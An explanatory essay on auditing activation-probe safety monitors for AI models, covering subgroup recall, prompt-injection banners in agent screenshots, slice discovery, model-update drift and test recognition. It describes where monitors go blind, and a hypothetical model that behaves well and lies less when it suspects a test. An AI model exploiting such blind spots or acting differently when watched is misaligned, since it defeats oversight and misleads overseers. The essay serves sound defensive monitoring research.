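The company first lists the harms and the forms of request that the probe should cover. The harms might include fraud and weapons, and the forms might include long documents, indirect wording and other languages. Six harms and five forms make 30 combinations. When the company sorts its existing test cases by combination, it may find that several combinations have no test cases. It then doesn't know the probe's recall on those combinations, even if the overall recall is high.

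Next, the company freezes the monitor: the version of the language model, the layer, the probe's weights, the rule for combining token scores, and the threshold. Adjusting any of these after seeing the results would inflate the reported recall. Gao stored a digital fingerprint of each threshold before testing, used the test set only once, and kept failed runs in the record. The company should also choose between candidate probes by their recall at the intended false positive rate. In one of Gao's experiments, training a probe for low false positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for an even lower rate lost recall.

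The third step is to withhold whole sources and whole categories of harm from training. As Fomin did with datasets, the company trains copies of the probe, each without one source or category, and tests each copy on the source or category left out. Withholding a category shows whether a probe trained on, say, fraud and weapons also detects requests for help with stalking. Suppose the copies' average recall is 71% on withheld sources and 52% on withheld categories. The company should then expect the frozen probe to miss many harmful requests of kinds absent from its training data.

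The company then takes requests that the frozen probe catches and changes one property at a time, such as length, position in a long document, language or wording. It keeps the intent the same, so any fall in recall comes from the change. Each harmful version needs a harmless counterpart with the same change, because the probe might flag any request in the changed form, harmful or not.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows why matched controls matter. The study used 80 recorded web-browsing tasks from a model that operates a computer by reading screenshots. In each task, the researchers added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot. A linear probe separated these steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But it did equally well at separating clean steps from ones whose banner had the same number of scrambled characters in the same font, colour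 and position. When the researchers compared malicious banners with scrambled ones, the AUROC was 0.489, about the same as guessing.

The probe had therefore mostly learned to detect a banner full of text. It may also have learned something about meaning, since it ranked malicious banners above harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718. However, the test had only 20 tasks, and the confidence interval runs from 0.585 to 0.867. A probe trained on malicious instructions hidden in a page's text or in tool results had an AUROC of 0.512 on banners, so good results on one route of attack did not predict good results on another.

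In the fifth step, the company trains a text-only classifier on the same data and sets it to the same false positive rate. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from the text, so any rule that uses activations could in principle use the text directly. A small text classifier may not learn that rule, however, so a probe may still do better. On the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, at thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, Gao's word-based classifier caught 37.8%, the probe 50.0% and the two combined 64.2%. On AgentDojo, at a 10% setting, a stronger text-based monitor caught 22 of the 38 successful attacks, the probe caught 20, and the two combined caught the same 22 as the text-based monitor alone.

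An even simpler comparison can reveal a faulty test. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on four numbers about each step, including the length of the prompt and how much longer it was than the clean version. This classifier had an AUROC of 1.000 both for instructions hidden in page text and for those hidden in tool results, while the probe had 0.705 and 0.771 respectively. Every attack had made the prompt longer, so a classifier could separate the two classes without using what the instructions said. The classifier would be useless as a monitor because a real service has no clean version to compare with, but its perfect score shows that the test doesn't measure detection of malicious content.

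Finally, the company reports recall and sample size for every subgroup, with the worst first. The results below are invented. Both monitors flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests.

| Kind of harmful request (invented data) | Cases | Caught by probe | Probe's recall (95% interval) | Text-only recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside 100,000 tokens of code | 100 | 4 | 4% (2–10%) | 68% |
| Indirect wording | 200 | 58 | 29% (23–36%) | 31% |
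| From a new source | 150 | 81 | 54% (46–62%) | 57% |
| In Swahili | 40 | 26 | 65% (50–78%) | 25% |
| With typing errors | 300 | 261 | 87% (83–90%) | 92% |
| Short, plain English | 1,000 | 970 | 97% (96–98%) | 96% |

The overall recall is 78%, but this figure depends on how many cases of each kind the company collected. The recall for each kind is more useful, and the text-only column helps explain it. For requests buried in code, the text classifier does much better with the same training data, so the fault is probably in how the probe combines its token scores. Both monitors miss most indirect requests, which suggests that the training data contained too few of them. The probe is clearly better in Swahili, but 40 cases are too few to tell whether its recall there is closer to 50% or 78%.

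The table should also give the false positive rate on the harmless partners in each row. A probe that caught 95% of harmful Swahili requests would be of little use if it also flagged 90% of harmless ones. Ideally the company would split each row further by whether the model answers the request, since a missed request does less harm if the model refuses it. If the company changes the probe to close a gap, it needs new test cases, because the old ones have influenced the design.

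### Searching for subgroups that nobody named

The rows of this table are subgroups the company thought of, and other subgroups may be hidden inside them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. Slice discovery automates part of the work a radiologist did by hand in their X-ray example. The company converts each harmful test case into a vector, such as the model's activations or the output of a general text-embedding model, and a clustering program groups cases with similar vectors. People then read the cases in the groups with the lowest recall and look for what the cases in each group have in common.

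Suppose the program finds that 44 of the 150 requests from the new source are written as comments in computer code. The probe caught 4 of these 44 (9%) and 77 of the other 106 (73%), which together give the 54% in the table. The company can now write new requests in this form, measure recall on them and add the form to its list.

The program needs the cases the probe caught as well as those it missed. Forty similar misses are a serious gap if the probe caught only four requests of that kind, but not if it caught 2,000.

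Some groups will have low measured recall by chance. Suppose the true recall is 90% everywhere and the program makes 50 groups of 20 cases. There is a 43% chance that at least one group will have a measured recall of 70% or less. The company therefore has to confirm each suspected gap on new cases, not the ones that revealed it.

The choice of vectors also limits what the program can find. Text embeddings tend to group requests by topic, so they may scatter indirectly worded requests among fraud, weapons and other subjects. Clustering the model's own activations won't separate disguised harmful requests from harmless ones if the model represents both in much the same way. The program will also probably merge a subgroup with only three or four test cases into a larger one.

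Most importantly, slice discovery can only group cases that the company already has and has labelled correctly. If no test case is written as a code comment, the program can't find a gap in the monitor's coverage of code comments. Running it on unflagged live traffic doesn't solve this, because nobody knows which of those requests the monitor missed.

### Whether an alarm for unfamiliar inputs can reveal a gap

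A linear probe gives no sign that an input is unlike its training data, so a developer might add a second detector for unfamiliar activations. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an activation vector lies from the average of ordinary ones, with each direction scaled by how much ordinary vectors vary along it. If the directions are uncorrelated,

distance² = sum over all directions of ((position − average) ÷ standard deviation)²

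Li and colleagues fitted such a detector to clean steps only. Its AUROC on the banners was 0.546, compared with 0.998 for the probe. It is unclear from the paper whether the detector's figure is for malicious or harmless banners. Either way, the detector barely distinguished screenshots with these banners from clean ones, even though none of the clean screenshots had such a banner.

One reason may be the number of directions. With 10,000 independent directions, the squared distance of an ordinary input from the mean is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. Shifting the input by five standard deviations along a single direction adds only about 25 on average, which is well within the normal variation. A probe that reads that one direction would detect the shift easily. Li and colleagues' detector used 107,520 numbers per step and had only a few hundred clean steps to learn from,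 which probably made the problem worse.

The detector did better on instructions hidden in tool results, with an AUROC of 0.740, close to the probe's 0.771. It scored 0.539 on instructions in the page's text. Even an AUROC of 0.740 is too weak for an alarm, because at a false positive rate of 1%, such a detector would usually miss most of the unfamiliar inputs.

For properties that a developer can name, a simple rule may work better. The short attacks in the training data for Google's cyber probes had fewer than 10,000 tokens. A rule that sent every longer prompt to a text-reading model would have forwarded all of the very long attacks, regardless of their probe scores. The rule uses more compute as long prompts become common, and someone has to think of length as a possible problem before they can write it.

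Many gaps may involve only familiar kinds of input. The indirect requests that Karne's monitors missed were, as far as the monitors could detect, much like everyday ones. Even a very sensitive alarm for strange inputs could fail to flag them, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that a monitor has no gaps.

### Alarm rules for agents that take many steps

The audit has to test the whole alarm rule, because an agent may take dozens of steps on one task and the probe scores each of them. The rule could require one score above the threshold, several in a row or a high average. If one high score is enough, false alarms accumulate over the task. Gao's figure of 40% for ten checks at 5% each holds only if the checks are independent. The false alarm rate per task can be as low as 5% if the same tasks set off every check, or as high as 50% if each false alarm falls on a different task. Keeping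 it at 5% over ten independent checks requires a rate of about 0.5% per check, which means a higher threshold and lower recall.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one case. Gao's main test on AgentDojo treated ten attempts at the same task as one case, which might suit a service that retries failed tasks. At a 5% setting, the text-based monitor caught 2 of 38 cases. When Gao counted only the first attempt and set the threshold again, it caught 5 of 14. These samples are small, but the underlying scores were the same, so recall figures for agents can be compared only if they are based on the same definition of a case.

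Breaking the results down by application showed that, at the 5% setting, Gao's monitors caught attacks only in tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service, and missed every attack in the other applications. The text-based monitor's false alarms were also all in Slack tasks, where its false positive rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

### Numerical differences between test and use

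A probe can also receive slightly different activations from the same text. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Services process requests in batches, and the batch size can change this order. The differences tend to be larger with 16-bit numbers, which many services use, because they are rounded more coarsely than 32-bit ones.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often changing the batch size or number format altered a probe's verdict, using 768 probes trained on three models to classify film reviews and text messages. These changes altered 0.076% of verdicts when the probes read the prompt and 2.8% when they read the 20th token of the model's output.

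Most of this increase came from changes in the text. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then continues differently. With one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the text within the first 20 tokens in 25% of cases. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs produced different text, compared with 0.15% where the text matched.

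The changes went about equally in both directions, so accuracy at the 20th token moved by only 0.31 points. Recall at a 1% false positive rate moved by at most 0.34 points. Numerical differences alone are therefore unlikely to create a large coverage gap, though safety probes may be more sensitive to them than these probes if more of their cases lie close to the threshold. A developer whose probe reads the model's answers should run the audit with the same number format and batching as the live service, or compare individual verdicts from the audit and the live service.

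### Updates to the monitored model

Updating the language model can do far more damage. The probe's weights and threshold stay the same, but the activations they apply to change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the unchanged probes to updated versions of the models. The table shows four of the updates.

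| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from 15.12 ÷ 1.01.) A company would soon notice 15 times as many false alarms. In the last row, the probe lost half its recall and false alarms almost stopped. Nobody would complain about fewer false alarms, and a reviewer could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

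The AUROC hardly changes because an update can shift harmful and harmless scores together. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless scores and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. If an update lowers every score by 1, the ranking and the AUROC of 0.983 stay the same, but the false positive rate falls to 0.04% and recall falls to 37%, very close to the result in the last row.

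Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim tested whether the new average and spread of the harmless scores were enough to account for the new false positive rate. In 63 tests across nine updates, an estimate based on both came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for an estimate based on the average alone.

The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. A developer keeps the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and estimates how many now score above it. Across many layers and updates, this check flagged 91.8% of the damaged probes, meaning those whose false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on the AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged probes. A statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 96.6% of them but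 cleared only 54.3% of the undamaged ones.

Resetting the threshold on the stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests. This repair doesn't guarantee that recall returns to its earlier level. In the first Mistral example, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair. Because the repair uses only harmless prompts, the developer has to repeat the subgroup tests to find out whether the update has opened a gap for one kind of harmful request.

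Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared how different kinds of update to two models affected probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, the high-stakes probes had a median AUROC loss of 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by nearly 12 points. Recall fell by 10 points for the harmful-request probes.

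The information usually survives fine-tuning. In 42 tests, probes retrained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair without labels, which runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and learns to convert the new activations into the old ones. It recovered at least half the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. When Shire and Kim tested this kind of repair, the AUROC stayed high, but the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one conversion method and in 13 of 27 with another.

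A probe can also read something more stable than raw activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tests probes that use an input's distances to a fixed set of example inputs. Ordinary probes lost 8.1 points after a small fine-tuning run on Qwen2.5-7B, while the distance-based probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average across the updates tested. Distance-based probes still need the same checks after an update, because a probe's threshold can drift even when its ranking of inputs doesn't.

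### When the model recognises the test

Constructed cases may differ from real ones in ways that affect the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested monitors that read the actions of AI agents. In its paper *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

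A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. This matters most for probes that detect the model's own misconduct. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the developer collects few lies, and those few may differ from the lies it tells in ordinary use. Recognising a test could also change the model's activations. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies in scenarios that the model takes for tests and 40% of other lies. If the model recognises nine tenths of the test scenarios, measured recall will be 85%, but recall in ordinary use will be close to 40%.

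Probes that read users' requests are less exposed, because a person writes the request and the model can't make it less harmful. However, artificial test requests may produce unusual activations, and a probe trained on them may partly learn to detect that they are artificial. A developer can compare recall on cases where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with recall on the rest. This check is partial because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

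Drawing on tests of unreleased models, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. These findings give developers a reason to repeat an audit with each new model rather than rely on an old result. However, both reports mainly concern monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning, so they don't show that probes are getting worse.

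### What developers publish

Anthropic's and Google's papers on deployed probes do not include a table like the one above for those probes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not report recall by language, length or wording. Google reports separate miss rates for different kinds of attack, but only for experimental probes. OpenAI's study by Tillman and Mossing does not report recall at a fixed threshold.

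System cards, which companies publish about the safety of new models, include some tests of monitors. AISI cites safety documents from all three companies, including those for Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra, for examples of tests that use constructed attacks. The monitors AISI discusses are language models that review an agent's actions, so their results can't substitute for measuring a probe's recall.

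To judge a deployed activation monitor's coverage, an outsider would need its recall for each subgroup at the threshold in use, the number of cases behind each figure, and the dates of the last test and the last model update. Companies have a reason to withhold some of this, because a list of weak subgroups would help attackers. They could give the full table to an outside evaluator and publish only the number of subgroups tested, the lowest recall and its sample size, without naming the subgroup.
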